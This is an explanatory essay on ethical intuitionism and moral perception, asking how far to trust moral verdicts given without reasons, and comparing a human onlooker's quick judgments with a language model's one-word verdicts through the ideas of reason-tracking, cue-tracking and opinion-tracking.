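# Moral perception and trained models: how moral verdicts given without reasons can be checked

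## Moral verdicts without stated reasons, in people and in trained models

Ethical intuitionism is the view that people know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from anything else they believe. British philosophers developed it between the late seventeenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Some of its current defenders hold that a person can literally perceive that an act is wrong. The question of how far to trust such judgments now also arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, and they too give moral verdicts, which are judgments that a particular act or choice is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. They often do so with great confidence and without stating any grounds, which are the facts about the case that make the verdict true.

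Suppose a student copies from notes hidden in a sleeve during an exam. An onlooker sees this and immediately judges it unfair and wrong, without first going through a principle about exams. Later, someone describes the scene to a language model, asks for a one-word answer, and gets "wrong". The verdicts agree, and presumably both are correct. But agreement on one easy case is weak evidence about the onlooker or the model, because very different processes could have led to the same answer.

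### What intuitionists claim

The modern debate starts with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Its opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argues that "good", like "yellow", stands for something simple, which can't be defined by listing its parts as a horse can. A physicist can say which light vibrations accompany yellow, but those vibrations are not what anyone means by the word. Similarly, all good things might share some further property, such as being pleasant, without that property being goodness. Moore called confusing the two the naturalistic fallacy. He held that goodness is a non-natural property, meaning one that is not identical or reducible to any property the sciences study.

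The yellow comparison supports only part of this, because yellow is simple but hardly non-natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* objects that Moore often conflated being irreducible with being non-natural, though a property can be both natural and irreducible. The entry lists eight ways philosophers have distinguished the natural from the non-natural, without choosing among them. Moore's better-known argument relies on open questions. A competent speaker can grant that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. So "good" does not seem to mean "pleasant", and the same test seems to rule out any other definition in natural terms. Critics reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. On their view, an open question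 tells us about the words but may not show that the properties are different.

Moore also held that people recognise what is good in itself by direct insight and cannot prove it from other truths. He did not extend this to acts. He thought that whether an act is a duty depends partly on its results, so evidence about those results is relevant. The onlooker's verdict in the exam hall would therefore not have been an intuition in Moore's sense.

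The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard held in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) that a person who has the facts straight appreciates an obligation immediately, as one sees that a three-sided figure must have three angles. She may first have to work out the facts. She may not see that telling a certain story is wrong until she realises that it will hurt a listener, or that she owes X a present until she remembers that X did her a kindness. Prichard counted this as ordinary thinking about the situation. For him, only the last step, recognising the obligation, is moral, and it is not inferred from premises. On this view, the onlooker at the exam may infer that the sheet contains notes and that the rules forbid them. Her moral judgment is still non-inferential in the relevant sense, as long as she does not derive the wrongness from those beliefs together with a principle.

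Prichard also thought that people believe obligations need reasons because they usually start from an incomplete description of the act. Someone might ask why one should give X a present, but the question doesn't arise if the act is described as "repaying X's kindness with a present". On this account, a reason is often just the missing part of the description. If the onlooker is asked why the student did wrong and says "because he was copying from hidden notes", she may be reporting what she saw rather than giving a step in an argument.

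W. D. Ross, the most influential of the group, was more cautious about single cases. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) described a set of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning services and not injuring others. Each is a consideration that makes an act right or wrong as far as it goes, but that another can outweigh. Ross thought it self-evident, like an axiom of mathematics, that these considerations count, at least to a mature person who attends to them. He called a judgment about what one ought to do overall "probable opinion" and compared it to a judgment that a poem is beautiful. An act usually has features that count for it and others that count against it, as well as effects nobody can foresee, and there is no principle for weighing the features together. So the onlooker can be certain that copying from hidden notes counts against what the student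 did, but not that it was wrong overall, since someone may have threatened to hurt his brother unless he passed.

Intuitionists disagree about whether intuition supports general principles or verdicts on particular acts, and their shared label tends to hide this. An argument that general principles are self-evident may not support verdicts on particular acts. Ross thought we grasp particular cases first. A child sees that keeping one promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and later grasps the general principle, much as she learns from matches and balls that two and two make four. But in each case she sees only a consideration in favor of the act, and her verdict on the whole act can still be wrong.

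Bedke notes in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that the traditional school's claims about moral knowledge can be separated from its other claims, including those about metaphysics. One can hold that people know some moral truths without inference and also that wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering. Intuitionists who think wrongness is non-natural have a harder task, since they must explain how anyone can be aware of a property that science cannot detect.

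Contemporary intuitionists mostly start from the claim about knowledge. Robert Audi, who also defends a theory of moral perception, defines a self-evident proposition as a truth that a person is justified in believing simply because they understand it adequately. Such a truth need not be obvious. It may take a moment's thought to see, for example, that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Sarah McGrath points out that the wrongness of encouraging children to smoke is obvious to most people but not self-evident, because a person could understand the claim perfectly without knowing anything about what smoking does.

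According to Bedke, most recent intuitionists have moved away from self-evidence, and many rely instead on what they call seemings. A seeming differs from a belief, because a stick half under water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. On this view, a moral intuition is a state in which it seems true that an act is wrong. Under Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to a person and she believes it on that basis, she has some justification, which further evidence can defeat. The onlooker would lose her justification if she learned that the examiner had allowed the notes. Bedke observes that the principle would justify the beliefs of someone deceived by a demon about everything, so a person can have this kind of justification and still be thoroughly unreliable. Philosophers who find this standard too weak also require that the process behind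 the belief be reliable.

Others appeal to perception instead of intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes someone who comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for fun, and raises the question of whether seeing this is enough to justify the belief that it is wrong. If it is, moral knowledge needs no special source. The perceptual view has more trouble explaining verdicts about imagined cases, where there is nothing to see. This matters for the comparison with trained models, because a model that works from text is closer to a person who reads about the student than to the onlooker in the hall.

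### What the moral features depend on

Nearly everyone in these disputes, whatever they think wrongness is, accepts that it depends on ordinary features of the case, which philosophers call base properties. In the exam, these include the notes, the rule against them, and the other candidates working from memory. According to the thesis of supervenience, two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement that matched the first in the amount taken, the customers' trust in him, what he did with the money and everything that followed would also have to be wrong. Non-naturalists accept this too, but McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, argues that it creates a problem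 for them, because they owe an explanation of why moral properties cannot vary without a change in base properties if the two kinds are supposedly distinct.

The thesis is hard to state exactly. If the base includes only natural properties, the thesis might be false, because two supernatural beings might differ morally without differing in any natural property. If the base includes all properties, the thesis is trivial, because any moral difference is itself a difference in the base.

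Supervenience describes a pattern without explaining it, which is its main limitation here. When a student takes hidden notes into an exam, the colour of the student's sleeve is a base property just as the notes are. Supervenience guarantees that the full set of base properties settles the verdict, but it doesn't identify which of them are the grounds. A judge who works from a description has a further difficulty, because any description leaves out most of the base properties. Two exams could fit the same description word for word and differ morally because the examiner had given the student permission in only one of them.

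### How a model gets from a description to a verdict

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and puts out probabilities. Software first cuts the description of the exam into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer combines them using the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, so that the list for "notes" comes to reflect the words around it. At the end every possible next token *w* receives a score *s*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

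p(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)) / the sum of exp(*s*(*v*)) over all tokens *v*

If "wrong" and "fine" were the only candidates and "wrong" scored three points higher, its probability would be 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The program then prints the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model does not have to look up a sentence like "cheating is wrong" to do this. The weights may do something equivalent, but we cannot tell from the answer.

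Training sets the model's weights, and the simplest kind to understand uses labelled examples. Each example pairs a description with a human judgment, called a label, that the model learns to reproduce. Delphi, a research system from 2021 that gave short verdicts on everyday situations, learned in roughly this way. The training program measures the error on each example as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. At p = 0.6 the error is about 0.51, and at p = 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

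Today's large models get most of their training from ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label. Developers then train them further on examples of following instructions and on people's ratings of their answers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) notes that until recently many researchers expected to have to program a moral theory into a machine or have it infer values from people's choices. Text prediction and the later tuning turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning, without anyone having to label anything as moral. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that identified broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had formed them from text alone.

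Suppose 100 people label the same description, and 90 choose "wrong" and 10 choose "fine". The model's average error is lowest when it gives "wrong" a probability of exactly 0.9, so the probability it learns to produce is an estimate of which label will turn up. In a model trained on text, the probability is an estimate of which word comes next, which later tuning shifts towards answers that raters liked. If the model says the act was "clearly" wrong, it predicted the word "clearly" in the same way. Neither estimate should be read as the probability that the student acted wrongly, unless the labels happen to be a good guide to that.

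### Reasons before, after or not at all

The exam model gave no reasons. It could instead have given its verdict and then explained it, or written out its reasons and then concluded. The order matters because a model generates each token based only on the text before it.

When a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. The explanation may still be accurate, if the model's computation of the verdict depended on the facts that the explanation mentions. But the model would probably have gone on to write a fluent defence of "wrong" even if that verdict had been a slip. When the reasons come first, they are part of the input from which the model computes the verdict, so they can influence it, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some of them justified their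 answers in terms of high principle while choosing actions that fitted a much cruder level of moral thinking. Many current models also write out reasoning that the product hides, so a model may have written several paragraphs of reasoning before a verdict that the user sees only as "wrong".

Listing good reasons is a separate skill from judging by them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that leading models wrote marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases that covered 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can say what matters in a case, but it doesn't show whether those considerations affect a model's verdict when it answers in one word.

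Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with a group from Google DeepMind and several universities on a paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence (UAB Reporter, 2026). Performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the group's "facsimile problem" is that nothing in a model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

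Intuitionists give a reason to distrust that last way of putting it. Prichard's onlooker does no moral reasoning, but if Prichard is right about her, she still judges as she does because of the hidden notes. A judge can respond to the right facts without arguing from them, so the absence of reasoning does not by itself show that a model is merely imitating. An honest onlooker who saw what was going on but is bad at debate could fail a test of how well she defends her verdict.

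### Three hypotheses about the same answer

It is more useful to ask what the verdict depends on, and there are three main possibilities.

The model may be reason-tracking, meaning that its verdicts depend on the morally relevant facts. In that case, it answers "wrong" because the student is using help that the rules forbid and the other students do not have. Its answer would change if the description said that the exam was open-book, but not if "slides a sheet out of a sleeve" were replaced with "looks at a sheet on his lap".

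Or the model may be tracking cues, so that its verdicts depend on wording or other features that merely accompany the relevant facts. In stories about exams, sleeves and furtive glances go with cheating. A model that had learned only this would be right about our student, but it would also condemn one who slid an inhaler out of his sleeve. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found this general kind of dependence in models that are now some years old. Very small changes in how the prompt labelled the answer options could alter which moral preferences a model appeared to have.

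The remaining possibility is opinion-tracking, in which the model gives the verdict that the people who supplied its training data would give, whether or not they are right. It says that copying from hidden notes is wrong because most people think so. If the data came from a school where everyone regarded whispering answers to a friend as simple loyalty, it would say that whispering answers is fine.

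Opinion-tracking is much harder than cue-tracking to distinguish from reason-tracking. People mostly respond to the relevant facts, so a model that predicts their opinions well will respond to those facts too. If it is told that the exam was open-book, it will change its answer, because they would have changed theirs. The two hypotheses predict different answers only where people are mistaken, and finding such cases requires an independent way of knowing the right verdict. Comparing a model's answers with people's answers cannot distinguish the hypotheses, yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations concentrate on this comparison.

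Both hypotheses can be true of the same model in different areas. It might track reasons in cases about cheating, where examples are plentiful and varied, but track cues in cases about medical consent, where examples are fewer and less varied.

High confidence doesn't show whether a model is tracking cues, opinions or reasons. If 99 in every 100 training descriptions that mentioned something hidden in a sleeve were labelled "wrong", a cue-tracking model would learn to give that label a probability near 0.99. An opinion-tracking model would reach the same figure if 99 people in 100 condemned the student. A reason-tracking model could reach it because the case is plain and labels on plain cases rarely conflict. Training rewards a high probability on the expected label, however the model arrives at it.

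The onlooker's certainty is open to the same doubt. Moore held that we can grasp a false proposition in any way that we can grasp a true one. Bedke recounts the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's warning that people easily mistake other things for intuitions: blind impulses, the results of quick half-conscious thinking, and current opinions that seem self-evident only because they are familiar. An onlooker who had grown up hearing that cheats are contemptible might feel just as sure as one who saw what was unfair about the notes.

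## What it means to see that an act is wrong

The onlooker in the exam hall saw a student copy from hidden notes. It is much harder to say whether she also saw that the copying was wrong, in the way she saw the notes. Philosophers usually argue about a more violent case from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977), in which you round a corner just as a group of young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. Almost anyone would judge at once that this is wrong.

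Almost everyone in the debate accepts the witness's verdict and that she reached it quickly, but they disagree about what produced it. She may have perceived the wrongness, much as she perceived the flames. She may have had an intuition, meaning that the act simply seemed wrong to her. She may have felt horror and judged the act wrong because of it. Or she may have applied a principle about cruelty to animals so quickly that she didn't notice.

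### Two claims about moral perception

*Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) uses dogs to separate moral perception from merely perceiving an act that is in fact wrong. A dog could watch the burning and see a wrong act without seeing that it is wrong. We can hear a lie in the same limited way. Suppose A has just received change for a hundred-dollar bill and tells B, who needs a small loan, that he has no cash left. A bystander who watched this hears a lie, but she may not register anything wrong.

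*Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk, 2023) quotes two theses from the philosopher Robert Cowan that set out what moral perception requires. According to the first, Ethical Perception, normal people have perceptual experiences in which something appears to have a moral property, and at least some of these experiences are accurate. According to the second, Perceptual Intuitionism, such experiences justify moral beliefs without any inference. The second thesis depends on the first, but one could accept the first alone. For example, a mixed couple holding hands might really look indecent to a man brought up to despise mixed marriages, but many philosophers would deny that this experience justifies him in condemning them.

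The first thesis also comes in stronger and weaker versions. In *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, Werner (2023) discusses a literal version, on which perceptual experience can represent moral properties as well as shape, colour and pitch. Sarah McGrath's version is weaker. As Wodak (2019) explains in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, she allows that a person's visual experience might not represent wrongness at all. The features the person does see may just prompt an immediate belief that the act is wrong, and McGrath thinks this is enough for perceptual knowledge.

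In *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, Lyons reserves "perceptual experience" for states with a sensory character, such as how red looks or how a square edge feels. He uses "perception" more broadly. Two people can have the same visual experience of a small animal, which looks like a mouse to one of them and like a shrew to the other. Lyons counts both appearances as perceptual because they come from a fast, automatic process set off by the sense organs. This process is mostly unaffected by what the person believes or wants, and she is not aware of its workings.

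Lyons's notion of intuition is even broader, covering the results of any process of this general kind, including those that the senses do not set off. He describes intuition as "knowing without knowing how you know", but he uses "knowing" loosely, since an intuition can be false. It can also be unconscious, unlike the seemings that Huemer relies on. Lyons doubts that we have perceptual experiences of many evaluative properties and thinks it somewhat unlikely that we perceive many of them, but he finds it highly plausible that we intuit many.

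He also warns against treating immediacy as the test. When he hears rain on his roof, he believes at once that the seats of his Jeep are getting wet. He doesn't consciously think that the top is down, but his belief about the seats depends on his belief that it is. The witness to the burning could likewise be relying on a belief she never consciously considered.

### Audi's account, step by step

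Audi has worked out the perceptual view in the most detail. In one of his examples, each family in line for food aid should get one box, but a family smaller than the others gets a larger box.

The process starts with ordinary seeing. An onlooker sees colours and shapes, and by seeing them she sees the boxes and the people. What she sees includes the base properties, on which the injustice depends. Some of what she needs isn't visible. Someone who watches a man slash a car's tyres sees a wrong done to the owner only if she knows that the car isn't his and has some grasp of what it means to destroy another person's property.

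The onlooker then has a sense of injustice. Audi says this sense is felt but not sensory, so she has no mental picture of injustice as she does of the boxes. It may be an emotion such as indignation, or only a feeling that the deed doesn't fit the situation.

This sense has to respond to the right things. Unease caused by the heat wouldn't count, even if she felt it while looking at the boxes. Audi requires the feeling to be integrated with her perception of the base properties, so that she feels the injustice as connected with the unequal shares. Jonathan Dancy objected that adding outrage to a perception of the base properties doesn't produce a perception with moral content. Audi replies that Dancy treats the outrage and the perception as merely added together, not integrated.

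Normally the onlooker also becomes disposed to believe that the distribution is wrong because it gives one family more, though she need not form the belief. Audi thinks that a small child with no concept of injustice might be disturbed to see one sick child given medicine and another refused it.

Audi counts this as perception rather than inference mainly because the onlooker's belief doesn't rest on a premise. This is a claim about what justifies the belief, and it leaves open what happens in the brain. Audi doesn't assume that every inference is conscious, since he grants that one belief can rest on another without any episode of reasoning. But he thinks moral beliefs formed in this way don't rest on other beliefs, even if the onlooker has some from which she could have inferred the verdict.

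Audi supports this by comparing moral perception to seeing that someone is furious. We see the red face and hear the screaming, but it would be odd to conclude that we never see the anger. He admits that the two cases differ, since we see anger through its effects and a wrong through the facts that make it wrong. He thinks we can perceive something in either way if the connection is reliable enough.

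Antti Kauppinen, in a review of Audi's 2013 book *Moral Perception*, doubts that a reliable connection is enough for perception. Nobody can see a ship by seeing only its wake, or see that a person is angry by looking at a scan of his brain, though his anger depends on what his brain is doing. Cowan, in his 2014 review, points out that the perceptual part of Audi's account seems to be the ordinary, non-moral part. The moral part is an accompanying feeling, and its reliability plausibly depends on the person's grasp of which facts make acts wrong, which she may not have got from perception. Audi answers that a person can be sensitive to those facts without believing any general proposition about them. A child who sees a stabbing may have a basis for thinking that the attacker is doing wrong before she believes that stabbings in general are wrong.

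That answer is plausible, but it shows only that the response needs no premises. Intuition or emotion could fit that description just as well as perception.

### The burning cat

On Audi's account, Harman's witness sees the gasoline, the fire and the animal's struggles, and has a sense of wrongdoing that responds to what she sees. An inferentialist, who thinks the verdict rests on premises, says that she sees the hoodlums burning an animal for fun, already believes that burning animals for fun is wrong, and concludes that this act is wrong.

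The obvious reply is that she isn't aware of drawing any conclusion. McGrath adds that people often couldn't state a non-moral condition that guarantees wrongness, so it is hard to see how they could be relying on one. Wodak finds neither point decisive. English speakers can tell instantly that "this sentence are ungrammatical" is ungrammatical, though many would struggle to state the rule correctly. If they can apply a grammatical rule that they can't state, they may be able to do the same with a moral rule. The moral rule may also allow exceptions. People who hear that Tweety is a bird reasonably conclude that Tweety can fly, though penguins can't, and "hurting animals is wrong" could work in the same way. But Wodak concedes that many linguists would explain the grammar example differently, by saying that speakers rely on linguistic intuitions.

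Lyons suggests a mixed account, in which the witness perceives the sadism and infers the wrongness from it. People often perceive the more specific thing first. For example, they see an object as a chair, then easily infer that it is furniture.

The best-known example of moral perception is fairly weak evidence for it. Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, concedes that nothing in the case rules out that the observer quickly inferred the verdict, and he prefers an example from Richard Werner. Fred is a utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. He has thought carefully about slavery and accepts that it would be justified in a few cases. Then he watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about slavery, decides that slavery is plainly wrong, and gives up utilitarianism. His principles implied that slavery could sometimes be justified, so it is hard to believe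 that he inferred the verdict from them. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon says that Fred had unconsciously held other principles all along, but Hutton thinks it uncharitable to attribute contradictory beliefs to everyone who changes their mind about ethics.

### The objection that wrongness has no look

Huemer and Indrek Reiland have both argued that we can't perceive wrongness because there is no way that it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in roughly this form:

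1. Perception justifies a moral belief only if the moral property has a look.
2. Moral properties have no look.
3. So perception justifies no moral beliefs.

The second premise is easy to believe. A burning cat and a forged signature are both wrongs, and they have nothing visible in common.

Justin McBrayer replies that "look" can mean several things, and that the argument fails on each meaning he considers. If it means a typical appearance, the first premise is false. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun don't resemble each other, yet we can see that both are dangerous. The encyclopedia objects that McBrayer leaves out the meaning his opponents probably have in mind, which is what it is like to see the thing. He doesn't explain what it is like to see wrongness in addition to the flames.

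Audi would say that critics are wrong to demand a picture of injustice, since nobody expects a picture when a person hears a lie. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants an image, but it makes the moral content of the perception depend entirely on the felt, non-sensory part of his account, which Cowan doubted was perceptual.

Lyons can grant that wrongness has no sensory look, because he thinks the same is true of much that we perceive. A novice who had exactly the same visual experience as an expert looking at a pileated woodpecker would still have no idea what bird it was. The expert perceives a woodpecker because her perceptual system identifies it as one, and no extra sensation is needed. This seems to be the better reply, but it means that introspection can't settle whether people perceive wrongness, since that depends on which process produces the verdict.

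### Judging cases that nobody has seen

A second objection starts from thought experiments and fiction. Wodak takes over McGrath's example of a frustrated adult in a grocery store parking lot who strikes a child across the face. McGrath asks how a witness would know that this was wrong. Wodak points out that her readers know it too, and they have only imagined it. His argument, which Hutton develops in a different direction, goes roughly as follows:

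1. People can know that an act in an imagined or written case is wrong.
2. They don't perceive that act, so their knowledge isn't perceptual.
3. Whatever explains this knowledge could also explain what people know about acts they witness.
4. Other things equal, one explanation of both is better than two.
5. So there is less reason to believe in moral perception.

Defenders of moral perception can answer that they claimed only that some moral knowledge is perceptual. The encyclopedia recommends this reply but warns that their account of imagined cases mustn't work equally well for real ones. Wodak thinks this will be difficult. If they say readers infer the verdict, McGrath's objections to inference apply again. If they say readers have an intuition, the witness could presumably have had the same one.

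The third premise is open to question, because people can often get the same kind of knowledge in two ways. We can find out that it is raining by looking out of the window or by reading a weather report. But the comparison is only a loose one, because the weather report states that it is raining, whereas McGrath's description states only that an adult struck a child, and the reader has to supply the verdict. That makes it more natural to think that readers and witnesses share some ability to get from the facts to the verdict.

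A perceptualist could instead extend moral perception to imagined cases. Hutton explores this option using Jennifer Church's idea that we perceive moral properties by imagining how a situation could go on, within limits set by the moral principles we accept. He then imagines Wilma, who starts with the same utilitarian beliefs as Fred, reads the novel *Roots* instead of watching the series, and changes her mind just as Fred did. If her principles had limited what she could imagine, the novel couldn't have overturned them.

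Ratajczyk thinks that Hutton gives up on imagination too early, and turns to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother-in-law thinks her son's wife vulgar and juvenile, suspects herself of snobbery, looks again, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and youthful. Murdoch lets us suppose that the younger woman has emigrated or died, so the change happens entirely in the older woman's mind. The example convincingly shows how someone might come to judge more fairly. But "seeing" someone who is no longer alive is very different from seeing a table or a flame.

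Wodak and Hutton agree that written cases count against the perceptual view. Wodak thinks they favour intuition, since an act can seem wrong to us whether it is real or imagined. Hutton thinks they favour emotion, because Fred and Wilma share a strong emotional response even though only Fred sees anything. Hutton adds a third character, Barney, who understands what the people in the series are going through but lacks the normal ability to share their feelings. Hutton predicts that Barney would keep his principles, and cites research suggesting that people with this deficit find it hard to make independent moral judgments unless they have rules to apply.

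Hutton's own counterexample is Mr. Jaded, a teacher who spots rudeness every time, can't say what rules he is using, and has long since stopped feeling anything about it. Hutton replies that Mr. Jaded may have emotions he can't detect, or may be inferring from principles he can't state. The first reply has some experimental support. People shown an emotive image too briefly to notice it can react physically and change how much they think a drink is worth, while reporting no feeling. But with both replies available, it is hard to say what Hutton would accept as a moral experience without emotion.

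### When beliefs shape what a person sees

Suppose the onlooker in the exam hall already thinks the student is a cheat. When he takes a crumpled tissue out of his sleeve, it looks to her like a sheet of notes. Philosophers call it cognitive penetration when a person's beliefs, fears or desires alter their perceptual experience itself. If she then treats what she saw as proof that he cheats, she is relying on evidence that her own belief helped to produce.

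The worry is more serious for moral perception than for most other kinds, because many of its defenders rely on this mechanism. They think people learn moral beliefs from their community, and that these beliefs later lead them to see acts as wrong. If the community was mistaken, its members will see wrongs that aren't there and take what they see as confirmation of their beliefs. How often the mechanism operates is also uncertain. The encyclopedia reports that critics attribute many of the supposed experimental demonstrations to shifts in attention or to poor methods.

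Lyons argues that a belief can influence perception without being what justifies the result. He imagines hiking through woods that he believes, for no good reason, to be full of snakes. The belief might make him mistake sticks for snakes, which would reduce his justification for what he thinks he sees. But it might instead make him better at spotting real snakes, with no false alarms, and Lyons says his beliefs about the snakes he spots would then be justified. That justification can't come from the original belief, which was itself unjustified. He suggests that a belief isn't serving as a premise if a fear or a vivid mental image with the same content would have had much the same effect.

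David Faraci makes a related argument about knowledge. Norm can see that Vera is angry only because he knows that scowls go with anger. By the same reasoning, Harman's witness can see that the burning is wrong only if she already knows that burning animals is wrong. If she learned that by perception too, we can ask what background knowledge she relied on then, and so on. If she learned it by reflection, her most basic moral knowledge isn't perceptual.

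Preston Werner replies that Faraci asks too much. People can see that something is a chair without stating a theory of chairs. They need only what Werner calls thin background knowledge, which is information below the level of belief that takes them reliably from one property to another. Werner's *A Posteriori Ethical Intuitionism and the Problem of Cognitive Penetrability* (2017) also distinguishes beliefs that distort an experience as it happens from the gradual effects of past learning, and finds only the first a problem. This is reassuring only when the past learning was good, because someone who learned from bigots will reliably reach the wrong verdicts.

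### What a system that reads text could satisfy

If someone describes the burning to a language model in two sentences and asks for a one-word verdict, the model will presumably answer "wrong". Audi's account sets three conditions, and the model could meet some of them and fail others.

A model that sees that an act is wrong would have to respond to the act's base properties, the non-moral features that make it wrong, as a reason-tracking model does. In Harman's example, hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. The model's verdict should change if the cat turned out to be a stuffed toy, but not if "teenagers" replaced "hoodlums". "Hoodlums" already expresses condemnation, so a reader could get the right answer from that word without considering the cat.

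Audi denies that moral perception in general is pattern recognition, because the facts that make an act wrong need not form a familiar pattern, but he accepts that some cases may be. So calling the model a pattern matcher isn't enough to dismiss it. An unfamiliar kind of wrong would be a better test than a familiar one, such as burning a cat.

The verdict would also have to be non-inferential. A model that writes out a principle and then applies it seems to be inferring. A model that answers in one word shows no reasoning, but Wodak's grammar example shows that it could still be relying on a rule. The billions of arithmetical steps inside the model don't settle whether it is inferring, since Audi allows any amount of processing in a human brain. For him, a belief is inferential if it rests on other beliefs, and it isn't clear that a model has beliefs for a verdict to rest on. Its weights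 may hold something closer to Werner's thin background knowledge.

The third condition is felt experience. Audi holds that every perception has some appearance in consciousness, and the word "wrong" on a screen is no evidence of that. A paragraph about how horrified the model feels would be little better, because a system trained on human writing would learn to produce such paragraphs whether or not it felt anything. Many current models also accept images, so their access to the base properties is closer to the witness's, but that doesn't help with this condition. If a model has no experiences, it has no moral perception in Audi's sense, however good its verdicts are.

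The objection from written cases suggests that a model's lack of perception can't by itself be a reason to reject its verdicts. McGrath's readers don't witness the act either, yet they know that the adult did wrong. What the model lacks depends on how the readers know this. If Hutton is right that they know it through emotion, a model without emotions is at best like Barney, who can apply the rules he has learned but can't discover by experience that they are mistaken. If they know it through intuition, whether a model could know it too depends on what intuition is.

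Lyons's version suits a model best. His intuitions don't require sense organs or consciousness, and he counts understanding what someone has said as uncontroversially intuitive, which suggests that reading a story and finding an act in it cruel could be intuitive as well. But Lyons has in mind processes that are largely unaffected by a person's other beliefs and wishes, and it isn't obvious that a model's verdict is similarly unaffected by the rest of the conversation. If a user could change the verdict by insisting that the hoodlums were only joking, the process would be less like perception than Lyons requires.

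Lyons holds that an intuitive process justifies its results only if it is reliable, so even a perfect fit wouldn't make the verdict justified. Nobody can find out by introspection whether a process is reliable. Lyons's account treats the model and the witness more alike than Audi's does, because in both cases we would have to study the process and check its results.

We would also have to decide what the verdict is about. Lyons points out that a recruiter's quick judgment could be that this candidate is qualified, which relies on beliefs about her work experience, or that anyone with such experience is qualified, which doesn't. Similarly, a model's "wrong" could mean that these hoodlums acted wrongly, or only that an act like the one described is wrong. If the hoodlums turned out to be actors and the cat a prop, only the second claim would be true.

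## Whether wrongness can affect what a judge perceives or a model learns

Lyons requires the process behind a quick judgment to be reliable. We can usually explain why ordinary perception is reliable. In an example from Crow's *The Mystery of Moral Perception* (2014), you grab a tomato, and its roundness acts on the nerves of your hand, which causes you to feel something round. If wrongness acted on people in a similar way, we could explain a good moral judge's reliability in the same way. But most philosophers who think wrongness is non-natural also think it causes nothing. Critics of moral perception base an objection on this, and a parallel argument seems to show that a model can learn only what people think is wrong.

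### The causal objection

The objection runs as follows:

1. A person perceives a property only if she stands in a suitable causal relation to it.
2. Non-natural properties cause nothing.
3. So nobody perceives non-natural properties, and if wrongness is one of them, nobody perceives wrongness.

The usual reason for accepting the first premise is that causal contact rules out beliefs that are true only by luck. Nourbakhshi, in *Perceiving Grounded Moral Properties*, imagines someone looking at a hologram of a cat when a real cat also happens to be there. She correctly believes there is a cat, but the real cat played no part in causing her experience, so she doesn't know it is there.

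Non-naturalists mostly accept the second premise, though Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, mentions Graham Oddie as an exception. The objection also doesn't rule out knowledge gained by inference. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the element germanium from a gap in his periodic table before anyone had encountered it, and Werner argues that with enough such evidence he could have known that it existed. This does little to help intuitionists, who say that we know some moral truths without inferring them.

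Harman also used the burning cat to argue that we can explain why the witness judges the act wrong by mentioning what she saw and the moral beliefs she already had. The wrongness itself seems to add nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon replied that the witness wouldn't have judged the act wrong if it hadn't been wrong, for example if the children had been petting the cat. Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, finds this test inconclusive, because we can't remove the wrongness without changing what the children do, and that change might explain the new verdict on its own.

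Faraci instead imagines a case that looks the same but involves nothing wrong. If the witness saw an animatronic cat and holographic fire, she would still judge that she was watching something wrong. He concludes that her moral perception rests on a non-moral experience, which is why he thinks it needs background knowledge. A motorcycle behind a convincing bus façade would also fool her, but Faraci doesn't conclude that nobody sees buses. He treats the cases differently because he thinks an experience of a bus may be the same experience as one of certain shapes and colours, whereas someone could take in everything non-moral about the burning without experiencing it as wrong.

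### McBrayer's reply

McBrayer thinks the objection requires too much. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reply, we want a non-accidental connection between moral beliefs and moral facts, and causation is only one way to get it. The witness is in causal contact with the flames and the struggling animal. These are among the base properties on which the act's wrongness supervenes, so an act exactly like this one couldn't have failed to be wrong. The wrongness she reports therefore isn't there by luck, unlike the real cat behind the hologram.

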